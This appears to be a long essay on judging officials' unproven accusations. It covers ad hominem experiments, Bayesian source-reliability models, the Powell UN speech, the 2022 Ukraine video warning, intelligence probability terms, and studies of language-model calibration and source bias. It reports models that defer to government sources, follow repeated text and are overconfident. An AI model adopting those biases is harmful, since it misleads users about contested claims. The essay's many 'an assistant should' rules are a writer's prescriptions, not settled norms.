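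In *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (2013), Oaksford and Hahn measured how convincing people found ad hominem attacks. They varied how reliable the target was, how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion, and whether the attack supported or opposed that conclusion. In one dialogue, somebody dismissed a man's opinion of Ford cars because he knew nothing about cars. In another, somebody doubted a woman's recommendation of a contractor because her father-in-law owned the firm. A control dialogue, which broke no rule of discussion, cast doubt on a scientist who had twice been caught tampering with results. The rule-breaking attacks worked no differently from the control, and a Bayesian model fitted the answers very well.

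Oaksford and Hahn said the conclusion needed further experiments. Each of their examples also gave the listener some reason to doubt the target's knowledge or honesty, so the examples don't show how people respond to a purely irrelevant insult.

Judges sometimes tell jurors to ignore evidence of a witness's bad character because a lawyer introduced it improperly. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) started from this problem in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*. They repeated the earlier pragma-dialectical experiment but measured how far each attack changed people's belief in the conclusion. The changes depended heavily on whether the attack was relevant to the truth of the claim, and the rules of discussion could not explain them. Bhatia and Oaksford concluded that jurors are very unlikely to be able to disregard such evidence when told to. They inferred this from tests of everyday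 arguments, not a trial, but it suggests that an assistant can't mention an official's past lies and then expect the user to set them aside. The assistant should include past lies that are relevant to the accusation and omit any others.

Collins and colleagues tested whether distrust of a speaker can make people believe a claim less than they did before, and whether a surprising claim lowers trust in the person who makes it. Participants rated a claim from 0 to 10, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, then rated it again after learning that either a nurse or a drug addict had said it. Other participants rated how reliable the speaker was before and after hearing the claim. The researchers ran both tests first on volunteers recruited largely through a Swedish university (99 for claims and 131 for speakers), then on paid online workers (79 for each).

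| Average change, on a scale of 0 to 10 | University volunteers | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim, after a reliable speaker made it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim, after an unreliable speaker made it | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in a speaker, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in a speaker, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 (inconclusive) |

Unreliable speakers lowered belief in both groups. This can't happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but a rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows it because a source can be "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than chance.

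The speakers probably didn't all deserve this. An earlier conference paper with the same title (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) lists them. They include an oven salesperson on commission, who might well mislead a customer, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who has no reason to get the temperature wrong more often than a random guess would. Some participants may therefore have overreacted. They may also have assumed at first that the unattributed claim came from somebody competent, then dropped that assumption when they learned who the speaker was. The published averages combine all the topics, so they don't distinguish between these explanations.

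### How surprise becomes distrust

It is reasonable to trust people less when they make a surprising claim, such as that the Earth is flat. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, trust in a source should fall whenever its claim seemed less probable than the chance that an unreliable source would make it whether or not it was true. But people disagree about which claims are surprising, and in politics they tend to disagree along party lines.

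Suppose two readers both think an official is 50% likely to be reliable, with *a* again set to 0.5. The official accuses a company of spying, which one reader had thought 20% likely and the other 80%. By Bayes' rule, the sceptical reader's trust in the official should fall from 50% to 29%, while the other's should rise to 62%. The official makes a second, unrelated accusation, which both readers had thought 20% likely. The sceptical reader should now think it 31% likely and the other 51%. They disagree about the new accusation only because they disagreed about the old one, and nobody has yet found out whether either accusation is true.

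The last experiment by Collins and colleagues found something similar with 416 online workers. Participants heard a speaker make an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a second claim on a different subject, without being asked about trust. They rated the second claim 0.64 points higher if the first had been expected. Comparisons with a group that heard no first claim were inconclusive, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from lost trust and how much from gained trust.

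The participants in these experiments didn't know any of the surprising claims to be false. Collins and colleagues stress that people were therefore responding to how accurate they expected the speaker to be, not to the speaker's record of accuracy. Such expectations can form far more often than anyone catches a speaker in an error, so the researchers think this could contribute considerably to political polarisation. Henderson and Gebharter reach a related result in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. They use a Bayesian model to show that two people's beliefs can move apart on the same evidence merely because they began with different levels of trust in its sources, even if neither lets their existing opinion distort how they read it.

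Partisan distrust can grow even when people on both sides reason sensibly. When an official says something that supporters expected and opponents doubted, supporters trust the official more and opponents trust the official less. If some opponents come to believe that the official is wrong more often than right, each new accusation will persuade them of the opposite.

Checking whether earlier accusations proved true can break this cycle. If an investigation confirmed the spying in the example, both readers should put the official's reliability at 67%, whatever they had thought of the accusation. So when an assistant discusses an official's credibility, it should cite earlier accusations that have since been confirmed or disproved. "This official often makes controversial claims" describes only how people reacted to the official, and it will strengthen whatever view the user already holds.

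### When distrust is an injustice

One of the speakers Collins and colleagues classed as unreliable was a housewife who had three children and enjoyed knitting. Her claim was about a nightclub. She may know less about nightclubs than the professional DJ she was compared with, but the description relies on a stereotype to make that point.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice about a speaker's social identity, such as race or sex, leads a listener to believe them less than they deserve. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. The prejudice harms him as someone capable of giving knowledge to others and leads to his conviction.

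Fricker accepts that listeners need generalisations about kinds of speakers, and she doesn't ask them to trust everyone equally. She also accepts that someone who misjudges a speaker through an honest mistake has not necessarily wronged that speaker. She objects to generalisations that people hold on to despite the evidence because of an ethically bad motive. Her remedy is for listeners to notice when prejudice may have lowered their trust and to raise it to compensate. In the source model, r should reflect what is known about this speaker on this subject.

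Distrusting a powerful official because of their office is seldom a testimonial injustice in this sense, since people usually believe officials more than they believe others. The accused is at greater risk of this injustice. If an assistant gives a Chinese company's denial less weight than an American company's, although neither has a record of false denials, it is judging them by nationality rather than evidence. It makes the same mistake with accusations if it trusts a rich country's ministry over a poor one's without knowing anything about either's record.

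José Medina, another philosopher, argues that believing one person too much often means believing someone else too little. Robinson's jury did both, because it could accept the accusation only by rejecting his denial. Someone who takes an official's accusation on trust treats the accused in much the same way. An assistant can reduce this risk by asking the same questions about both sides: what each could know, how accurate each has been, and what evidence each has shown.

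### "Regulatory capture" and the merits of a proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law for the most advanced AI systems. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, responded that the plan was obvious "regulatory capture".

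*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Accusing Amodei of it is an attack based on his financial interest, which is real. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slowed its competitors could be worth a great deal of money.

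But the interest doesn't show that the proposals are bad. Even if Amodei cared only about profit, a 60-day wait would be no more or less useful for catching a dangerous model before it helped build the next one. Outsiders can examine whether the wait would work without knowing his motives.

Sacks also argued against the plan itself, writing that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This argument would deserve an answer no matter who made it. Its strength depends largely on which models the law would cover. Amodei was writing about frontier AI, and a law that exempted small models would avoid much of the problem. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates see risks in smaller models too, especially those that people can download and modify, and a complete exemption would leave those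 risks unaddressed.

Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported more than a year earlier that Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. In the source model this means a high *a*, so repeating the charge against the same company gives readers little new information. The report also discussed whether Sacks was being hypocritical, because he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles, and whether Anthropic was, because it warned about AI while spending billions to build it. Neither question helps readers decide whether fixed costs would hurt small developers.

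Amodei's interest matters for the parts of his case that rest on his word. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A reader who can't inspect the company's schedule has reason to want confirmation from someone outside Anthropic. Support from other large AI companies would help less than it might seem to, since those companies could also benefit from rules that burden small competitors.

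A speaker's interest also matters when deciding who should have power over the rules. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine and still asked whether the industry should police itself. Someone can consistently support a waiting period and think Anthropic should have no part in enforcing it.

An assistant asked about this dispute should therefore attribute the accusation of "regulatory capture" to Sacks, say what Anthropic stands to gain, and spend most of its answer on the proposals' costs and benefits. If the assistant is Claude, the user has another interest to consider, because Anthropic makes Claude. Claude can't remove that interest, but it can explain Sacks's argument about costs fully enough for the user to judge it without trusting Claude.

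## How much should one believe when no evidence is shown?

When an official accuses someone without publishing proof, a reader has both the accusation and the lack of evidence to weigh. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of the accusation depends on how much the reader trusts the official, and that of the missing evidence on the kind of accusation.

Rejecting a claim because there is no evidence for it is called the "argument from ignorance", and textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) argues that such arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content. Looking into a garage and seeing no elephant is an excellent reason to think there isn't one, but seeing no fleas is only weak evidence that there are none.

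### What missing evidence is worth

The weight of missing evidence is a likelihood ratio:

P(none shown if the accusation is true) / P(none shown if it is false)

The simplest version sets the bottom number to 1, assuming that an official who makes a false accusation has no proof to publish. The top number depends on how often a true accusation of the same kind would come with public proof. The table starts from the earlier example, in which a reader thought an accusation was 20% likely and raised that to 43% after hearing it from an official with an even chance of being reliable.

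| Accusation | Chance of public proof, if true | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person faces charges in an open court | 90% | 0.1 | 7% |
| A company cheated on a government contract | 40% | 0.6 | 31% |
| A foreign spy agency is planning an operation, according to secret sources | 5% | 0.95 | 42% |

These percentages are illustrations, but an assistant can still ask what record a true accusation would have left by now. Criminal charges normally leave a docket entry within days, whereas a technical report on a cyberattack may take months. A missing record is therefore weaker evidence against the accusation on the first day than two years later.

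An assistant also has to allow for the chance that its search missed proof that exists. Suppose that public proof of a true accusation would exist 90% of the time, but the assistant's search would find that proof only 70% of the time. The chance of finding no proof of a true accusation is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 0.37, and belief in the accusation falls to 22% instead of 7%. An assistant should infer very little from an empty result if it ran only one query, in English, about an accusation made in Turkish.

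Setting the bottom number to 1 ignores officials who support false accusations with forged or misread material. If they did so for 30% of false accusations, the bottom number would be 0.7, and the ratio for the spy agency would be 0.95/0.7, about 1.4. Missing evidence would then make the accusation slightly more likely to be true, because a government willing to invent the charge might also have invented evidence.

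### Can officials hide behind secrecy?

One objection is that this reasoning rewards officials for calling their evidence secret. An official with no proof can say "it's classified" and move the accusation from the first row of the table to the last, where showing no evidence barely reduces how much one should believe it.

In the formula, the excuse of secrecy can keep belief from falling but can't raise it. A reader who fully accepts the excuse stays at about 42%, which depends only on how plausible the accusation was beforehand and how far the reader trusts the official.

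The reader also doesn't have to accept the excuse, which is another unproven claim from the same person. If the reader thinks it equally likely that the proof is secret (0.95) and that it would have been public (0.1), the ratio is the average, 0.525, and belief drops to 28%. The reader can also check the excuse against past practice. The United States published a detailed indictment when it accused five Chinese officers of hacking in 2014, so an official who says that hacking evidence can never be public is overstating the case. It also matters whether the government has shown the file to anyone outside it, such as a judge or opposition legislators.

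The objection still has some merit in the long run. If an official's accusations are never resolved, nobody can find out that the official was bluffing and adjust their trust accordingly. This is a reason for an assistant to state plainly that an official has shown no evidence, even when the lack of evidence barely changes the probability that the accusation is true.

### Which reports count as corroboration

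Independent reports from other people can make up for evidence that the official withholds. Each one multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. In the running example that ratio is 3, so independent reports from three officials multiply the odds by 27.

Ten news outlets quoting one official count as one piece of evidence, because they would have quoted the official whether or not the accusation was true. An assistant that treated them as ten independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 3 for each outlet, or by about 59,000 in total, and raise its estimate that the accusation is true from 20% to more than 99.9%.

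Many sources are only partly independent of each other. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) studies sources that report separately but share a background, such as economists who attended the same poor school. In an extreme version, the sources are either all reliable or all unreliable. Two agreeing reports then have a ratio of (r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²), which is 5 when r and a are both 0.5, compared with 9 for independent sources.

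| Number of reports | All repeat one official | Separate, but reliable or unreliable together | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| 3 | 43% | 69% | 87% |

Corroboration also restores trust in the first speaker. In the earlier example, a surprising accusation lowers the reader's trust in the official from 50% to 29%. A second independent report raises it to 46%, and a third raises it to 58%. Madsen and colleagues found the same fall and recovery in people's ratings of sources. The ratings dropped again when participants learned that the sources shared a background.

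Agencies of one government are often closer to the first column than the last. They may read the same intercepted message, copy each other's reports, agree on a text before publishing it, and answer to the same president. Allied governments exchange intelligence too, so a second country's support may rest on what the first country shared. Public disagreement between agencies can be more informative than agreement, because officials usually have reasons to present a common position. An assistant should look for how each agency learned what it is reporting, and say so when the public record doesn't show that.

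### Powell at the United Nations

On 5 February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. According to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), he played intercepted conversations and displayed satellite photographs and drawings of factories on trucks. He said that "solid sources" supported every statement. He put Iraq's stock of chemical agent at 100 to 500 tons and said it had at least seven mobile factories for biological agents. He said that an Iraqi chemical engineer had supervised one of these factories and that three other sources supported the account.

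American forces invaded the next month. Investigators then searched the country and found no biological stockpiles, no mobile biological factories, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, concluded that the main intelligence assessments on these weapons "were all wrong". The agencies had been right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the UN allowed.

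The chemical engineer, whom intelligence officers called Curveball, had made up his story. Powell cited four sources, but the WMD Commission found that virtually all of the agencies' information on mobile factories came from this one man. The speech also included information from another fabricator, whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier. The commission noticed a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence briefing, where a series of reports on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

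Several agencies handled Curveball's story without adding any independent knowledge. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that German intelligence interviewed him and shared its reports with the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which passed them to the CIA. The CIA never spoke to him and worked from translations of German texts. The Germans refused to vouch for what he had said. One CIA division chief says he warned the agency's leaders before the speech, but the leaders deny this.

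Powell seems to have been sincere. According to the WMD Commission, he was trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, and the doubts about Curveball never reached him. A listener who asked only whether Powell was honest would have trusted the speech too much, because the accuracy of a claim also depends on everyone who passed the information along. If four people in a row each pass it on accurately 90% of the time, independently of one another, it arrives intact only about 66% of the time.

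The agencies also misread missing evidence. Powell showed photographs of bunkers that he said had held chemical munitions, and said inspectors found them clean because Iraq had emptied them. The trucks in the photographs might have counted as evidence of hiding, but the empty bunkers could not. A country that hides weapons well may leave a bunker empty nearly as often as a country that has none, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. It can't be above 1, because a country with no weapons always leaves the bunker empty. The WMD Commission found that some analysts had treated contradictory information as a sign of continued concealment, which made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

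The agencies had good reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons, and after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that its nuclear programme was larger than they had expected. The commission thought it reasonable to start from the idea that Iraq still had weapons, but found that analysts had let this harden into a presumption.

The public could check some of the case at the time. Powell acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium or for rockets, and investigators later concluded that rockets were the best explanation. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the UN's nuclear inspectors, told the council in March 2003 that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A careful reader could have given the nuclear accusation much less weight before the war, though the claim about the mobile factories was far harder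 to check.

### The warning about Ukraine

Ned Price offered far less in February 2022, when Matt Lee pressed him about the staged film that Russia was allegedly planning. Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of planning "staged" video as pretext for Ukraine attack* (2022) reported that he gave no proof, in order to "protect sources and methods". According to the State Department transcript (2022), he accused Russia more broadly of planning to stage attacks and blame them on Ukraine, and a film with corpses and actors playing mourners was one possibility.

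Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022) noted that Britain backed the claim. Britain may have had its own source or relied on the American one, but a reader couldn't tell which.

American officials had been warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine for weeks before it began on 24 February 2022. The public could check part of that warning because commercial satellite photographs showed Russian troops gathering near the border. Many observers thought Russia was bluffing, and the photographs didn't prove that it would attack, but they were evidence from outside the government.

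The claim about the film should be assessed separately. Price was more careful than many summaries of what he said. He called the film "one of a number of options" and said that the United States didn't know whether Russia would use it. An assistant that wrote "the US said Russia would release a fake video" would misstate the accusation before assessing it.

No film matching Price's description is publicly known to have appeared. Price had already said that this wouldn't show there had never been a plan, since the aim of publicising it was to stop Russia from going ahead. "But then it's unprovable," Lee replied. Both had a point. If Russia had such a plan, there was perhaps an 80% chance that exposing it would lead Russia to drop it. The film's absence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lower belief in the plan from 43% to about 38%. But an official who predicts something in order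 to prevent it gives up the easiest way of being proved right, so confirmation would have to come from documents or a witness.

The invasion gives the claim some indirect support by raising trust in American intelligence on Russia. In the source model, one confirmed accusation raises an official's reliability from 50% to 67%. If the official then makes a separate accusation that a reader had thought 20% likely, the reader's estimate rises to 56% instead of 43%. This applies only if the same people and methods produced both claims.

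There were also reasons to find the film plausible before Price spoke. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The U.S. warning of a fake Russian video isn't Alex Jones territory* criticised Price's performance but argued that the accusation fitted Russia's past use of fabricated evidence. Shortly before the invasion, Russian-backed separatists displayed the bodies of people they said a Ukrainian bomb had killed. Experts consulted by Bellingcat, an investigative group, found cuts on one skull that pointed to an earlier autopsy. This supports the broader claim that the Russian side would stage attacks, but it doesn't show that Russian intelligence was preparing the film Price described.

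### Why two famous cases give no base rate

Powell was wrong despite presenting a lot of evidence, while the main warning from Price's government proved right even though Price presented none. Two cases can't show that exhibits don't matter or that American intelligence has improved. People remember these two because the stakes were enormous and the outcomes became clear, and most official accusations have neither feature. Someone could choose two other cases and reach the opposite result.

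To estimate the base rate, meaning the share of such accusations that prove true, researchers would need a list of all the accusations officials made without showing evidence over some period, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. They would then have to follow each one for years and report how many remained unresolved. Fact-checkers' counts don't provide a base rate, because fact-checkers pick claims that seem doubtful or important.

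In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that the analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. But the analysts were writing for other officials. A minister can choose which of their findings to announce and leave out the doubts, so public accusations could be considerably less accurate than the reports behind them. An assistant shouldn't assume that a minister's statement is as reliable as the Canadian forecasts, or that the false claims about Iraqi weapons were typical.

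### Putting uncertainty into words

American intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for probability, partly because of the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate used confidence language without explaining it. After the estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required reviews of how well the agencies expressed uncertainty. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms.

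| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale can help an assistant interpret official statements. If the September 2026 advisory on distillation used "likely" in the directive's sense, the agencies left a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government didn't know about the distillation.

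The directive separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgment is. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. They might also give an accusation from one unknown witness a 50% chance, but with very little confidence, because one more document could change the estimate completely. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers may confuse them. An assistant could follow the same rule by writing: "The accusation is roughly as likely as not. That estimate rests on one official's word, so confidence in it is low."

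Readers don't always know what the words mean. In a study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people interpreted terms such as "likely" in climate reports closer to the way the reports intended when the numbers appeared beside the words. An assistant that uses the scale should therefore also give the numerical range if it has some basis for the estimate.

The Brier score is a common way to check how accurate such estimates are. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the claim proves true and 0.49 if it proves false, while saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

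Under the rule, a person who thinks a claim has probability q but states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so stating one's actual belief gives the best expected score, and exaggerating or hedging makes it worse.

The score measures more than calibration. If 40% of the claims on a list are true, someone who says "40%" about every one of them is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, but doesn't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. Researchers therefore usually compare a forecaster with this kind of constant guess.

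### Whether models know how sure to be

An assistant that calls accusations "likely" is useful only if the ones it describes that way prove true about as often as the word implies. Researchers have tested this mainly on events whose outcomes came after the model's training data ended.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. A constant guess would have scored 0.24, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better with 0.227, and the other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433. The models were told to give the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 probably often gave its confidence in its own answer, including when that answer was "no", which may partly explain why its score was the worst. It gave a figure below 50% only once, yet 65% of its yes-or-no answers were right when only 40%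 of the questions resolved to "yes". The error rates at high confidence avoid most of this problem and are still poor. When the models gave a figure above 90%, their answers were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time, depending on the model.

Newer models did not improve much when they answered from memory. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without letting them search. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), against about 0.216 for a constant guess. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. These modest gains may be overstated, because Sonnet 4.6's training data ran until January 2026 and could have included some of the answers. Only 34 of the later questions were about geopolitics, the category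 closest to most official accusations, and the models' scores on those ranged from 0.102 to 0.229.

Systems that search and combine several models do much better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several such systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment runs a team of superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation. The result shows that AI systems can produce good probabilities, though a chatbot giving a quick answer may use none of the steps that made those systems accurate.

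Accuracy also doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by answering 10% every time. The model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, so its ranking of the problems was more useful than the probabilities themselves.

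Language models seem to be most overconfident on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 older models, mostly on questions with known answers. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on easy tests. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence and were right about 10% of the time.

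An accusation that rests on secret evidence may never be confirmed or refuted, so there may never be an answer to score a model's estimate against. Prediction markets leave out such questions because traders need a result. Good scores on elections or football matches are therefore only indirect evidence that an assistant's "likely" can be trusted when a minister accuses a company of spying. Until somebody tests that directly, an assistant should give a numerical probability only when it can cite a basis for it, such as the official's record on similar accusations. Otherwise it can name the missing evidence and say whether that evidence would normally have appeared by now if the accusation were true.

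## Do models change their verdict when the speaker changes?

Bayes' rule sometimes gives an assistant reason to believe one speaker more than another, but the assistant shouldn't change its verdict because of a name that has no bearing on how likely the speaker is to be right. Researchers test for this by showing a model the same text attributed to different speakers, and they call any resulting change in its verdict a speaker effect. Several experiments resemble some part of the situation where a minister accuses someone without proof, but none so far reproduces it.

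### Government agencies against everyone else

An assistant that searches the web often finds two documents that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the kind of source behind each document affects which one a model follows. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

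A model might already know a real fact from its training, so the researchers invented 373 people, buildings, companies and other entities. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions that couldn't both be true. They also invented the sources, such as the civil registry of a fictional town, a local newspaper, a named person or a social media account like @GrantedMortal7505.

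Each model saw both descriptions and had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer, first with no sources and then with a source named for each description. Their preference score is the difference:

preference for A's source = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

If naming the sources raises the probability that the model chooses A from 50% to 65%, the score is 15 percentage points in favour of A's source. Subtracting the first probability from the second removes any tendency to choose A because of its content. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer because of its position.

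Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. All of them also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

For facts like these, the ranking is mostly sensible. A civil registry is in a better position to know someone's date of birth than a stranger on social media, and it gains nothing by getting the date wrong. A ministry that accuses a foreign company may have much to gain, and the company may have posted its denial on social media. A model that used the same ranking in that case would favour the accuser before looking at any evidence. Schuster and colleagues didn't test such accusations, since their government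 sources were agencies that keep records, not politicians. Their models also had to pick an answer without first reasoning or writing an explanation, so the ranking might be weaker in a normal conversation.

In another test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". This was the right answer when the prompt named no sources, because nothing favoured either description. Nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, and the three OLMo-2 models gave it 1% or less. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59%. Naming the sources usually changed these figures slightly. A model that behaves this way with official accusations would tend to choose a side when it should say that nobody outside the government can tell.

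A model's answer about which sources it trusts does not reliably predict what it will do. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually gave the same ranking they had shown when choosing between documents, only more emphatically. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the ranking was reversed.

### How repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then paired one government source with social media accounts that contradicted it, and varied how often the accounts' version appeared. The table shows the average change in the preference score for each arrangement, compared with a single account and a single copy.

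| What supported the accounts' version | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, with a separate copy of the text for each | 33.9 |
| Two accounts, both named above one copy | 6.2 |
| One account, with the same text printed twice | 30.0 |

In the first and third arrangements, every model switched to the version from social media. Printing one account's text twice had almost as much effect as adding a second account with its own copy. But when the second account appeared only as a name above the same copy, the models kept favouring the government's version. The models responded mainly to the number of copies, although only the number of independent witnesses should matter.

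With a real accusation, repetition would usually help the official, because a search is likely to find more articles repeating the accusation than reporting the denial. The experiment didn't cover that case, but the models also favoured repeated text when it had no source, so there is little reason to expect them to ignore repetition that supports a government.

Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept an unchanged copy as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise this quantity:

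0.2 × D(teacher, student; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when one of the texts appears twice. The researchers trained the student with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested it on unseen government and social media sources.

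The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source faced unattributed text. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a government source faced social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. That rise may be unwelcome, since a developer who wants a model to ignore repetition may not want it to defer more to the state.

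The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in this experiment, because the copies were identical. News outlets reword what they copy, and nobody yet knows whether the training would help with reworded copies. For now, an assistant has to trace each article back to whoever first made the claim.

### A poster's job and a poster's record

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, studied whether a model doubts a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. They took claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated true or false, and paired them with invented social media profiles. In the closest comparisons, one poster appeared in four versions that differed only in occupation, such as line cook, warehouse lead, accountant and vice-president of a logistics company. They measured how much more likely the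 model was to answer "false" for the lower-status versions.

They compared models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training clearly increased doubt about lower-status posters in only two models, Tülu-3 70B and OLMo-2 32B. Both used versions of Tülu-3, an openly published training recipe. Meta's own post-training of the base model for Tülu-3 70B had no such effect, which suggests that the recipe was responsible, not the underlying model.

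The effect was less than one percentage point, but too large to be explained by changes in how the models reacted to irrelevant details, such as the poster's star sign or favourite colour. In OLMo-2 32B, it appeared again on new claims.

Before post-training, OLMo-2 32B was slightly more likely to answer "true" when the poster had a lower-status job, but afterwards it was slightly more likely to answer "false". The researchers could identify the poster's job from the model's internal activity almost perfectly at every stage, so training hadn't made that information easier to find. They then calculated the average difference in activity between lower- and higher-status versions of a poster. Adding this difference artificially pushed the model from before post-training towards "true" and the trained one towards "false". The change appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns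 from example conversations, and the researchers confirmed the pattern on 400 new claims using predictions they had fixed in advance. They searched 866,138 training conversations and found no single cause.

The reversal made little practical difference. The poster's job changed the final true-or-false verdict in about 2% of comparisons, both before and after training. Before training, these changes slightly favoured lower-status posters, and afterwards they roughly cancelled out. A larger effect would amount to testimonial injustice, because a poster's job is almost no evidence of whether the claim is true.

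In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki had seven commercial models rate 800 claims on a scale from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false). The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5; Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. None rated claims as more likely to be false when the poster had lower status. After correction for testing seven models, only Haiku 4.5 showed a reliable difference, and it rated lower-status posters' claims slightly more leniently, by 0.6 points.

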